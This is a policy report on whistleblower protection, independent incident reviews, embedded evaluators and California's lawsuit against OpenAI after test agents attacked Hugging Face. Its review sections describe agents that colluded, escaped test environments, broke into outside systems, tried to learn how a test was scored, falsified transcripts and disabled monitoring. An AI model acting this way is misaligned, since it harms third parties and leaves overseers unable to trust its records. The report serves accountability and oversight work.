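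None of these remedies corrects the safety failure. A developer can reinstate an employee and pay her in full while the test result she complained about stays unpublished. Someone who wants the result disclosed must still go to a regulator or bring a separate legal claim.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Employees could bring a federal claim under the U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced on 15 May 2025 as S.1792. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the House version, H.R.3460. The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors at any company engaged in commerce, not only frontier developers. It bans punishments including dismissal, threats, blacklisting and harassment.

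The bill protects reports of two kinds of problem. An "AI security vulnerability" is a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology. An "AI violation" is a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The person reporting needs only a reasonable belief that the vulnerability or violation has occurred.

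Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts have not required a catastrophe to apply the "substantial and specific danger" standard, which already protects federal government employees. Suppose an OpenAI engineer had told a federal agency in June 2026 that the company's test agents could break into other companies' systems and that managers were ignoring the risk. California might not have protected her, because the likely damage was far below SB 53's threshold for a catastrophic risk. The federal bill probably would have protected her. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* prefers the federal bill to SB 53 because the bill protects more people and a wider range of reports.

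However, the bill does not treat a breach of state law as an AI violation. An employee who reported only that her company had missed SB 53's 15-day deadline would have to connect the delay to a federal law or a substantial danger. The bill also covers only reports to government agencies, members and committees of Congress, and people in the company with authority to act, so it would not cover Korbak's conversations with METR. Staff at an outside testing firm may find it hard to use the bill against a developer that pays the firm rather than them.

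An employee would begin a claim by filing a complaint with the Secretary of Labor. If the department had not made a final decision within 180 days, and the employee had not caused the delay in bad faith, she could take the case to a federal court and ask for a jury. The bill uses the procedure and burdens of proof from a federal law on aviation whistleblowers, so the employer would again need clear and convincing evidence.

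Legal 500 describes the bill as giving whistleblowers six years, but that limit applies to the court case. The aviation procedure allows only 90 days for the complaint to the Labor Department. An employee who waited a year to see whether she could find another job might therefore lose her claim.

An employee who won would get her job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. Someone who earned $400,000 a year and spent a year out of work could receive $800,000 in back pay, 80 times California's maximum penalty for a single violation. No contract or company policy could waive these rights or force her into arbitration before she sought relief.

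AIWI's *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026) praises the bill's ban on forced arbitration and its protection for internal reports, but asks Congress to bring the rest up to the best existing practice. Sayidali and colleagues also support the bill but argue that it does not yet address all the pressures that keep AI insiders quiet. For example, the bill offers no financial reward and leaves companies free to use non-disparagement agreements against people who criticise them only in public.

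Congress had not passed the bill by early November 2026. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and in late September Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Both versions lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and supporters would then have to reintroduce them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress. The bill has sponsors from both parties, so competition from other AI legislation may affect its prospects more than the change of majority.

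### Thirty whistleblowers

Evidence about how whistleblowers fare comes mainly from older industries. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) uses a random sample from two lists of notable whistleblowers, one from the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group, and the other from Wikipedia. The cases date from 1978 to 2020, cover 15 industries, and include Erin Brockovich's campaign against a Californian utility and Harry Markopolos' warnings about Bernard Madoff's investment fraud.

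For each case, Beri and Baker used interviews, news reports and academic work to fill in 58 fields on the whistleblower, the organisation, the wrongdoing, the reporting process and the person's motives. Each case typically took 90 minutes to three hours. Where the evidence was unclear, they gave a range, counting none of the unclear cases as having the feature for the lower figure and all of them for the upper.

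| Feature | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Worked for the organisation at fault | At least 90% |
| Apparently had a moral motive | At least 87% |
| Had a grudge | At least 33% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
| Made their last report to an outside party | At least 83% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Lost their job unjustly | 20–30% |
| Received death threats | 13–23% |
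| Suffered harm to their career | 43–57% |
| Feared retaliation before reporting | 43–83% |
| Doubted that anyone would act on the report | 40–83% |

Half of the first reports went to someone inside the organisation, but most people eventually reported outside it, which suggests that internal channels often failed them. People doubted that anyone would act about as often as they feared retaliation, and a law that only protects their jobs would not address that doubt.

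Beri and Baker make ten recommendations for a government office that would handle AI whistleblowing:

1. Pay whistleblowers a large share of the penalty.
2. Set penalties high enough to cancel out the gain from breaking the law.
3. Ban retaliation, ideally with an authority that enforces the ban without waiting for a complaint.
4. Offer witness protection to people who receive threats of violence.
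5. Accept anonymous tips, through a lawyer or an online platform.
6. Protect whistleblowers' identities with strong cybersecurity.
7. Employ enough staff to process the tips.
8. Publicise the programme, including through mandatory training.
9. Build trust with public endorsements and visible results.
10. Advise people who are unsure whether they have seen a breach.

The sample can't be used to estimate how likely an AI employee is to suffer retaliation. It contains only well-known people who got their information out, and retaliation may be part of what made them well known. An employee whose manager quietly fixed the problem would not be on either list. Anonymous whistleblowers are probably missing for the same reason, as Beri and Baker acknowledge.

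The study also lacks a comparison group of people who saw wrongdoing and kept quiet. Beri and Baker looked for information about silent colleagues but found too little to publish. Without such a group, the counts can't establish that anonymity or legal protection makes people more likely to report. The sample is small, so even as an estimate for everyone on the two lists, the 57% figure for retaliation has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

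### Paying whistleblowers

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays successful whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects. Beri and Baker report that its programme recovered more than $4 billion between 2010 and 2023. An employee of an AI developer might already qualify if a hidden safety failure also misled investors. The False Claims Act lets private people sue over fraud against the federal government and share the proceeds. It might apply if a developer lied about safety to win a government contract.

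Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections* credits whistleblowers with nearly $53 billion, about 70% of the money the government recovered in civil fraud cases between 1987 and 2023. The firm represents whistleblowers, so it has an interest in the argument. The figure shows that whistleblowers' information is valuable, but some of them might have come forward without a reward.

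Experiments offer more direct evidence. Beri and Baker cite a review which found that rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing. Only four people in their own sample used a legal process that could have paid them, so the low share with a financial motive is weak evidence of how people would respond to a real offer. Critics worry that money could weaken people's moral reasons for reporting, but the experimental evidence on this is mixed.

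Rewards could also attract false or opportunistic tips. Beri and Baker argue that false tips seriously damage compliance only if they succeed, because a company that expects a penalty whatever it does has less reason to obey the law. Sorting the tips still takes work. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and paid 47 people, and critics say only 30 to 50 employees sort the tips. An AI office would find sorting harder when tips involve ambiguous test results, which few officials can interpret.

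A reward tied to the penalty may also tempt an employee to wait until a small failure grows into one that carries a larger penalty, or to skip the internal channel that could stop a dangerous test the same day. The SEC's rules reduce the second problem. If an employee reports internally and then goes to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats her tip as if it had arrived on the day of the internal report, so she keeps her place ahead of anyone who went to the SEC in the meantime.

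For frontier AI, the larger difficulty is that penalties are small. SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation, so an award on the SEC's scale would be $100,000 to $300,000. Kokotajlo had several times that amount at stake. If a developer has broken no law, there would be no penalty to share. Beri and Baker suggest paying AI whistleblowers more than 30% unless penalties rise, but warn that a very generous scheme could make companies resist other rules, such as audits. They suggest starting with a few laws and expanding the programme gradually.

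## Independent reviews after an incident

Outside reviewers can compare logs, test results and interviews from several teams, whereas an employee can report only what she has seen. The reviewers also don't work for the managers whose decisions they examine. SB 53 doesn't require a review after an incident, so the developer usually decides whether to allow one and on what terms.

### How to judge a review

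A developer that chooses and pays its own reviewers can pick a lenient firm, and firms that want more work have a reason to be lenient. Reviewers who take no fee may still depend on the developer for data, computing power and future invitations.

The agreed scope limits which failures the reviewers can find. If they may study only what the AI agents did, they can't establish whether a manager ignored a warning. According to The Decoder, METR thinks an independent investigation of misbehaving agents should cover the models involved, the safeguards in force, whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR also thinks investigators should trace the behaviour to its causes in training and check whether the developer's planned fixes would work. It expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, though a narrower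 one could give the public basic facts sooner.

Reviewers often get much less time than that. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outside evaluators testing models before release still tended to get only days. Two organisations had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Access also varies in depth, with some evaluators able only to question a model and read its answers, while others can examine part of its internal workings or retrain it. After an incident, reviewers also need the original logs and a chance to question the staff involved.

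Even a thorough review can lose its value if the developer controls what is published. A developer with a veto can suppress the whole report, and one with a broad right to redact can remove the evidence, leaving readers with conclusions they can't check. If nobody has to respond to the recommendations, the developer can accept the report and change nothing.

### The review of the Hugging Face attack

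OpenAI agreed to an outside review on 29 July 2026, eight days after it disclosed its role in the attack. Two METR staff members, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, carried it out with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000, to analyse the evidence.

The two sides settled on seven questions. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the nature of the ExploitGym test had contributed to the behaviour. The question was reasonable, but the answer could shift some of the blame from the company to the test. OpenAI also set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July.

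OpenAI first gave the reviewers two days on its premises and later invited them back twice, for a total of six days. The return visits greatly improved the evidence. On the first two visits, the reviewers had about 285 transcripts (records of an agent's actions and reasoning), which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the reviewers pointed out gaps, OpenAI ran a broader search that brought the total to about 1,300. It also handed over 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board. The reviewers spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, but they couldn't search the company's systems themselves.

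They found that roughly 1,200 agents, each meant to work alone, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents' activity seemed aimed more at learning how the test was scored than at stealing the answers. Redwood Research, which published the same report as a web page, attributes about 95% of the activity to an internal research model and about 5% to the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

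In response to the question OpenAI added, the reviewers reported that an estimated 30–40% of ExploitGym's target programs were impossible to exploit in the intended way. Agents given impossible tasks searched widely for ways to cheat. But their instructions clearly allowed only the intended method, so the faulty tasks explain why the agents tried to cheat but don't show that they misunderstood the rules.

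### What the reviewers could not establish

The reviewers could not run experiments on the internal model mainly responsible for the attack. OpenAI said it had closed the model to its own researchers too. The agreement also excluded the questions of whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have caused worse harm in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The day before it reached the agreement, METR had published a post that listed all three as subjects for an independent investigation.

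The extent of the security breach was also out of scope. Hugging Face could learn from the report why the agents attacked the company, but would need its own logs or OpenAI's help to work out everything the agents had reached.

The records were not fully reliable. Agents had falsified entries in at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%. All the cases the reviewers noticed were small tests, but they couldn't rule out subtler falsification. By 19 July, agents had also gained access that would probably have let them alter the message board, which OpenAI did not copy until the next day. Wijk and colleagues thought significant changes were unlikely. OpenAI assured them that it had not redacted the transcripts, and they saw no sign that it had.

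The three reviewers had six days, far too little time to read the evidence themselves. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so the reviewers relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that the reviewers sometimes took a while to notice. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. The reviewers noticed no deliberate lies but were not confident that they would have caught one. The counts of messages and participants are probably more reliable than the descriptions of what the agents under study intended, which required more interpretation.

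### OpenAI's account and the limits of independence

OpenAI published its own report on the same day. It drew partly on the outside investigation, but the reviewers did not see it in advance or check its claims. OpenAI's report describes events from May onwards, including poor communication between its teams, and sets out its planned changes. The reviewers concentrated on how the agents behaved between 7 and 13 July. They did not test OpenAI's estimate of how much sooner its new monitoring would have raised the alarm.

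OpenAI said it chose 26 June as the starting date because an agent first gained administrator access to one of its internal tools that day. The reviewers weren't asked to confirm this. The choice also excluded from the review what OpenAI staff saw in late May, which matters more than anything in the transcripts for establishing when the company knew it had a problem.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the reviewers' report. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed the reviewers to quote 30 of them publicly, and they paraphrased some of the rest. The reviewers could tell readers whether a redaction affected their conclusions. They said that, apart from the redactions marked in the text, no redaction had removed anything important to those conclusions.

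Wijk and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that concern that a report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents had influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their findings, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell what a team without that concern would have written. OpenAI later dismissed its main technical contact for the review in a dispute over his communication with METR.

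Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticised the short time on site and the reliance on AI agents, and concluded that the work was "not exactly a complete study". The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. The reviewers had described both limitations themselves. In OpenAI's favour, the company let the reviewers return twice when they asked for better data, and it shared records that no American law required it to show them. The reviewers called the exercise an excellent precedent, which is fair if later reviews have a wider scope.

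### Placing reviewers inside the company

OpenAI and METR had to negotiate access after the attack, while OpenAI was still investigating it. Outside reviewers already working inside the company could have started sooner. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving outside evaluators employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in the developer's offices. Banks and nuclear plants already host inspectors similarly.

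METR carried out the first such assessment of a frontier developer in March 2026, when one staff member spent three weeks testing part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. The tester found several previously unknown weaknesses. According to METR, one would have been very hard to spot without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

Charnock and colleagues set out seven choices that a developer and its evaluators have to make:

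| Question | Options | What they recommend |
|---|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; the agents' permissions and security controls; how well models follow their developers' intentions | All three as a minimum |
| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff and documents | All of these, with the access of an employee doing similar work |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, a flexible one, or continuously | Continuously |
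| When do they assess? | When the developer chooses, at regular intervals, after an event, or unannounced | All the time, with targeted investigations after serious incidents |
| What terms apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agreement on all of them in advance |
| What do they publish? | Nothing, a statement that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
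| Who hears about serious concerns? | Nobody in particular, a senior safety employee, an oversight body such as the board, or a government body | The senior employee, then the board; in time, a government body if the others fail to act |

They would let a developer redact sensitive information, but not findings that are merely embarrassing. Evaluators would state whether a redaction affected their conclusions. The developer would then publish a plan listing the recommendations it intended to adopt, and report on its progress. The review of the Hugging Face attack did not cover OpenAI's planned repairs, so it had no comparable follow-up.

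Developers have reason to hesitate, because evaluators may overhear trade secrets unrelated to their task and a court may later demand the evaluators' records. For example, a US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Charnock and colleagues suggest background checks, company-owned laptops and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor. They also mention exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw before publication. After an incident, such a clause would defeat the purpose of the review, because the developer would have the most reason to withdraw when the findings were worst.

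### What Anthropic has delivered

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators regardless of what its competitors did. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments.

The team has six researchers. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs welcomed the step but said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their time just keeping up with the internal documents. He pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners.

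Anthropic says its evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Yet its first named embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic will pay directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Accenture is probably too large to depend on Anthropic, but it could lose business if a harsh report damaged the relationship. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial dealings with the developers they assess.

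Separate work by METR shows some of what reviewers with good access can publish. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR could share its main conclusions freely, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative.

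Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up. That is a good reason to keep methods secret, but outsiders can't judge whether Anthropic removed only what it needed to. METR reduced the problem by publishing a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

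Anthropic let METR publish a review that partly disagreed with the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic had more control over an earlier review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could have redacted parts of the document or vetoed all of it. Anthropic did neither, and the METR reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its report, so they could assess its argument but could do little to check the facts.

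METR is also investigating three incidents at Anthropic in which models left faulty test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. That investigation will be more comparable to OpenAI's because it concerns actual intrusions.

### What OpenAI has delivered

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators employee-like access soon after Amodei did. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, under separate terms for each. In a footnote reported by Mother Jones, OpenAI conceded that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed in October.

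Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, has published the terms of its review of OpenAI in unusual detail. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit, starting in early December, to examine OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. OpenAI pays for computing but not for the work, and it approves the individual staff members. Transluce can ask for more access and will report any requests OpenAI refuses. It says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

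The most serious restriction is that Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was one of these. If Transluce found a similar danger in another such model, it could tell the board's Safety and Security Committee but not the public or a possible victim. The committee will receive the full report, and Transluce can also take disputes over access and redactions to it.

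NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation. An employee with evidence of a hidden failure could therefore hardly report it to them confidentially.

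OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. thezvi welcomed the choice of partners and noted that OpenAI started the pilot voluntarily, but judged that the pilot did not meet Altman's commitment. A fuller assessment by Transluce, planned for early 2027, will better test whether OpenAI intends to honour that commitment.

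### Audit laws and the White House accord

Illinois requires more outside scrutiny than California does. Its SB 315 obliges large frontier developers to commission an annual independent audit from 2028. Charnock and colleagues quote the provision, which requires the auditor to check compliance with the section of the act it appears in. That section also requires developers to publish a safety framework describing how they use outside evaluators.

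An annual audit could reveal that a developer had ignored its own rules for months. It is less suited to investigating an attack, because an auditor checking compliance may arrive long after the event and has no particular duty to establish how it happened. The law also lets the developer choose and hire the auditor, although it requires the audit itself.

California nearly adopted a similar rule in an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required annual independent audits from 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how far they involved outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to use any. The state's newer law, AB 1405, covers auditors. As introduced in 2025, the bill proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way for people to report an auditor's misconduct. A register can help a developer's critics find out who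 audited it, but doesn't require the developer to commission an audit.

The only federal measure is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of several AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed on 29 September 2026. According to Anthropic, the signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. According to thezvi, OpenAI presented its November pilot as fulfilling this pledge, which he found plausible. If the pilot does fulfil it, a developer can keep the pledge while deciding what the evaluators see, whom they meet and which findings they publish.

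### The Australian hearing

The parliamentary inquiry that questioned OpenAI's Jason Kwon in Sydney on 6 October worked differently, in that OpenAI did not choose the members, pay them or write their questions. Its members could ask about matters the company had kept out of the Hugging Face review, such as when its staff knew of an incident and why they had not told the victim sooner.

But politicians had much less technical access than METR. A committee can't check a witness's summary of a log unless it has the log and someone who can read it. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI had also avoided a public hearing. Australian parliamentary committees can generally summon witnesses and demand documents, but they would struggle to enforce those orders when the people and records are in California.

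Some of the best evidence in the process came from emails and text messages that the Australian government released to parliament. Outsiders could compare them with OpenAI's account, and they also showed the agency's delay in finding OpenAI's warning. A review commissioned by OpenAI would have had no power to obtain those messages.

Parliamentary privilege generally prevents Australian courts from using a witness's testimony to a parliamentary committee to establish liability. This makes it safer for a company to apologise, but anyone seeking compensation would have to prove the same facts with other evidence. A committee can recommend changes and embarrass a company that ignores them, but it can't order OpenAI to repair a system or compensate anyone.

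### Accident boards and confidential reports

Transport authorities have faced the same conflict for decades. Witnesses have a reason to keep quiet if investigators' findings can lead to damages or punishment. Barring that use of the findings lets people learn more about the cause, but victims may lose useful evidence.

The US National Transportation Safety Board determines the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes, while other authorities deal with penalties. The board can subpoena documents and testimony. Federal law bars claimants from using the board's report in a lawsuit for damages, but they can use the facts its investigators collected. For example, an injured passenger can rely on a maintenance record but not on the board's opinion about what went wrong.

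The NTSB also relies on expertise from the companies it investigates. It normally invites the airline and the manufacturer to take part, but it leads the investigation and decides what to release. In the Hugging Face review, OpenAI set the dates, supplied the records and could redact the report.

Confidential reporting addresses smaller mistakes before they cause an accident. Since 1976, NASA has collected reports from pilots and other aviation workers for the aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA removes names and other identifying details before sharing the lessons. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can waive the penalty for someone who reported it to NASA within ten days of the event or of becoming aware of it. The violation must have been inadvertent, and the protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

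Both models assume investigators can obtain evidence the company doesn't fully control. An aircraft accident leaves wreckage, radar data and flight recorders, which the operator must preserve. After an AI incident, most of the evidence is on the developer's computers, and the agents under investigation may have altered it. This makes candour more important, because investigators may not know a record exists unless someone tells them. It also makes a promise of protection riskier, because investigators can't easily tell a full confession from a partial one.

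Even a board with legal powers can fail to obtain the evidence it needs. After a panel blew off a Boeing 737 in flight in January 2024, the National Transportation Safety Board asked Boeing for records of the factory work on that panel. Boeing said it couldn't find any, and it had recorded over the security camera footage. A board for AI incidents would face the same problem if developers could delete logs before it arrived. Developers would need to be legally required to preserve records after a serious alert, and the board would need the power to copy them directly.

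Victims' records can fill some of the gaps. Hugging Face published its own timeline of the intrusion, the German wiki kept a history of the agents' edits, and Services Australia had logs of its portal. Investigators could check a developer's account against these records, but would learn little from them about what its managers knew. A law could keep a board's conclusions out of damages claims, as in aviation, while letting courts see logs, alerts and the dates of internal messages. That would protect an engineer's frank opinion about a faulty safeguard without hiding when the company learned of the fault.

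Confidential reporting is harder to transfer from aviation to AI. Thousands of pilots can make the same error, so removing a name usually hides the person. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so readers might identify the company from the description of its model. The aviation scheme also protects individuals who make honest mistakes, which is different from protecting a company that decides to stay silent. Similar protection for developers would need a short deadline and direct notice to the victim. Under a ten-day rule, OpenAI would have lost any claim to leniency because of its delay in telling Services Australia about the Medicare files.

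## Government enforcement and private lawsuits

A court can make a developer hand over documents, pay compensation or change how it works, none of which an outside reviewer can do. But a court can act only if someone with the right to sue brings a case. Public authorities have the widest powers, while private claimants usually have to show that the developer's conduct harmed them.

### Complaints to an authority

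Anyone can complain to a state attorney general or a federal agency, even if they have no lawyer and haven't suffered a loss. The authority decides whether to investigate, and the complainant generally can't force it to act. The complainant doesn't become a party to any case that follows, so they have no vote on a settlement.

This discretion is especially important under SB 53 because only California's attorney general can sue for the act's penalties. The law firm O'Melveny notes that these penalties apply to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents, but SB 53 sets no penalty for failing to do so.

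The best-known complaint under SB 53 came from the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group. In February 2026, the group alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk as "High". According to Fortune (2026), the group argued that if the framework was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little of developers.

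The attorney general's office told Fortune only that it enforces the state's laws. It does not appear to have announced any finding, so the allegation remains unproved. To prove it, the state would first have to show what OpenAI's own rules required.

### From investigation to lawsuit

California's case over the Hugging Face attack moved much faster. By 6 September, Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened a formal investigation. He served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena at the end of the month, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). On 16 November, he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The suit also names 100 "Does", placeholders for defendants the state may identify later.

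The California Attorney General says OpenAI responded to his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders about selected incidents. He particularly objects that OpenAI would not detail every incident it knew about. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

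OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and will continue to. The two accounts may be partly compatible, since a company can supply documents regularly while withholding the ones investigators most want. Without seeing all the questions and answers, outsiders can't tell how much OpenAI held back or whether it had a legal reason.

The state uses the subpoena answers to support its request for court orders, arguing that nobody outside OpenAI knows how many incidents there were. It does not make a separate legal claim over the answers. Suing also gives the state stronger ways to get evidence, including sworn testimony and document requests supervised by a judge. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Bonta's office has invited anyone with relevant information to contact it, so former employees and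 affected website owners may supply some of the missing information.

### The alleged 80 losses of control

OpenAI told the attorney general's office that there had been more than 80 incidents. NPR reports that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found. If so, OpenAI gave the state important information that it had not given the public. The company's answers therefore had some substance, although a total is of little use without dates, causes and the names of those affected.

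Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which could suggest 80 similar attacks. The complaint alleges only that OpenAI lost control of agents during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that nobody has separately confirmed 80 cyberattacks. The state would need the record of each incident to show which ones harmed or endangered anyone else.

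### The claim of unfair competition

California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state needs to prove only one of the three. To prove a fraudulent practice, it has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public. It doesn't have to prove that OpenAI intended to deceive anyone or that a particular customer relied on those statements.

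The state says OpenAI repeatedly told users and the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments they could not escape. It says OpenAI was in fact removing protections during its experiments, and that in the weeks before the attack the company ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak.

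OpenAI could argue that people should read each assurance alongside the company's published warnings. The attorney general himself says OpenAI has been warning of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. But a general warning that models may become dangerous does not correct a false statement about how closely staff watch a particular kind of test. It will also matter when OpenAI gave each assurance and whether the assurance covered internal experiments or only public products.

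IBTimes UK reports that the state's claim also covers the agents' unauthorised access to software repositories, websites and government databases. This part of the case would not depend on what OpenAI told its customers.

### Where SB 53 comes in

California is suing under the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's nuisance provisions, which the complaint cites on its first page. Neither claim is brought under SB 53, and the complaint's opening summary of the allegations does not mention it. The state could still use SB 53 indirectly, because a breach of another law can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. If the policies that OpenAI allegedly ignored include its published safety framework, the state could argue that ignoring them also violated SB 53. Ignoring an unpublished internal rule would not support the same argument.

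The older law has several advantages for the state. It covers misleading business statements on any subject, even those made in good faith. It has no threshold like the one Cal OES believes the Hugging Face attack did not meet. It also lets a court issue an injunction, while SB 53's enforcement section provides only for penalties.

The October 2025 agreement that cleared OpenAI's restructuring includes binding security commitments, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report. If OpenAI broke that agreement, Bonta could have a separate ground for action, though the November suit does not rest on it.

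### The claim of public nuisance

A public nuisance is something that unreasonably interferes with the health, safety or property of a considerable number of people, such as a factory that pollutes a town's air. California argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer, and that this danger outweighs the social value of unsafe tests. The state can ask a court to end a nuisance without first finding everyone the nuisance has harmed.

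California courts have applied nuisance law to products before. In 2017, an appeals court upheld an order requiring former makers of lead paint to pay for removing the hazard from older homes, because they had promoted the paint while knowing it was dangerous. That case could help Bonta, who says OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them anyway. But lead paint stayed on the walls until someone removed it, whereas OpenAI can say that the Hugging Face attack is over and that it has since strengthened its safeguards.

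The state therefore needs evidence of a continuing danger. It cites OpenAI's October report that agents inside the company had been able to disable monitoring. According to the Associated Press, it also cites research OpenAI published a month later showing that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. If tests still run in similar conditions, the nuisance claim does not depend only on what happened in July. OpenAI may reply that responsible developers should publish such findings, and that using them against it will make other companies more secretive.

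### What California wants and how OpenAI replies

California wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI tests its models, which Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* describes as requirements for monitoring systems and secure test environments. The state also seeks civil penalties, the return of money or property that OpenAI obtained through unfair competition, and disgorgement, which would require the company to give up profits from the alleged misconduct. NPR reports that the state wants monetary damages, but the title of the complaint lists only abatement, an injunction, civil penalties and other equitable relief. The case is unlikely to compensate Hugging Face for all its losses.

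OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared "to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying misaligned behaviour.

Similar incidents at other companies don't excuse OpenAI if its own assurances were false. They matter more to the remedy, because a judge may hesitate to impose detailed rules on one company when its competitors run comparable tests. Bonta's office has said it is monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law.

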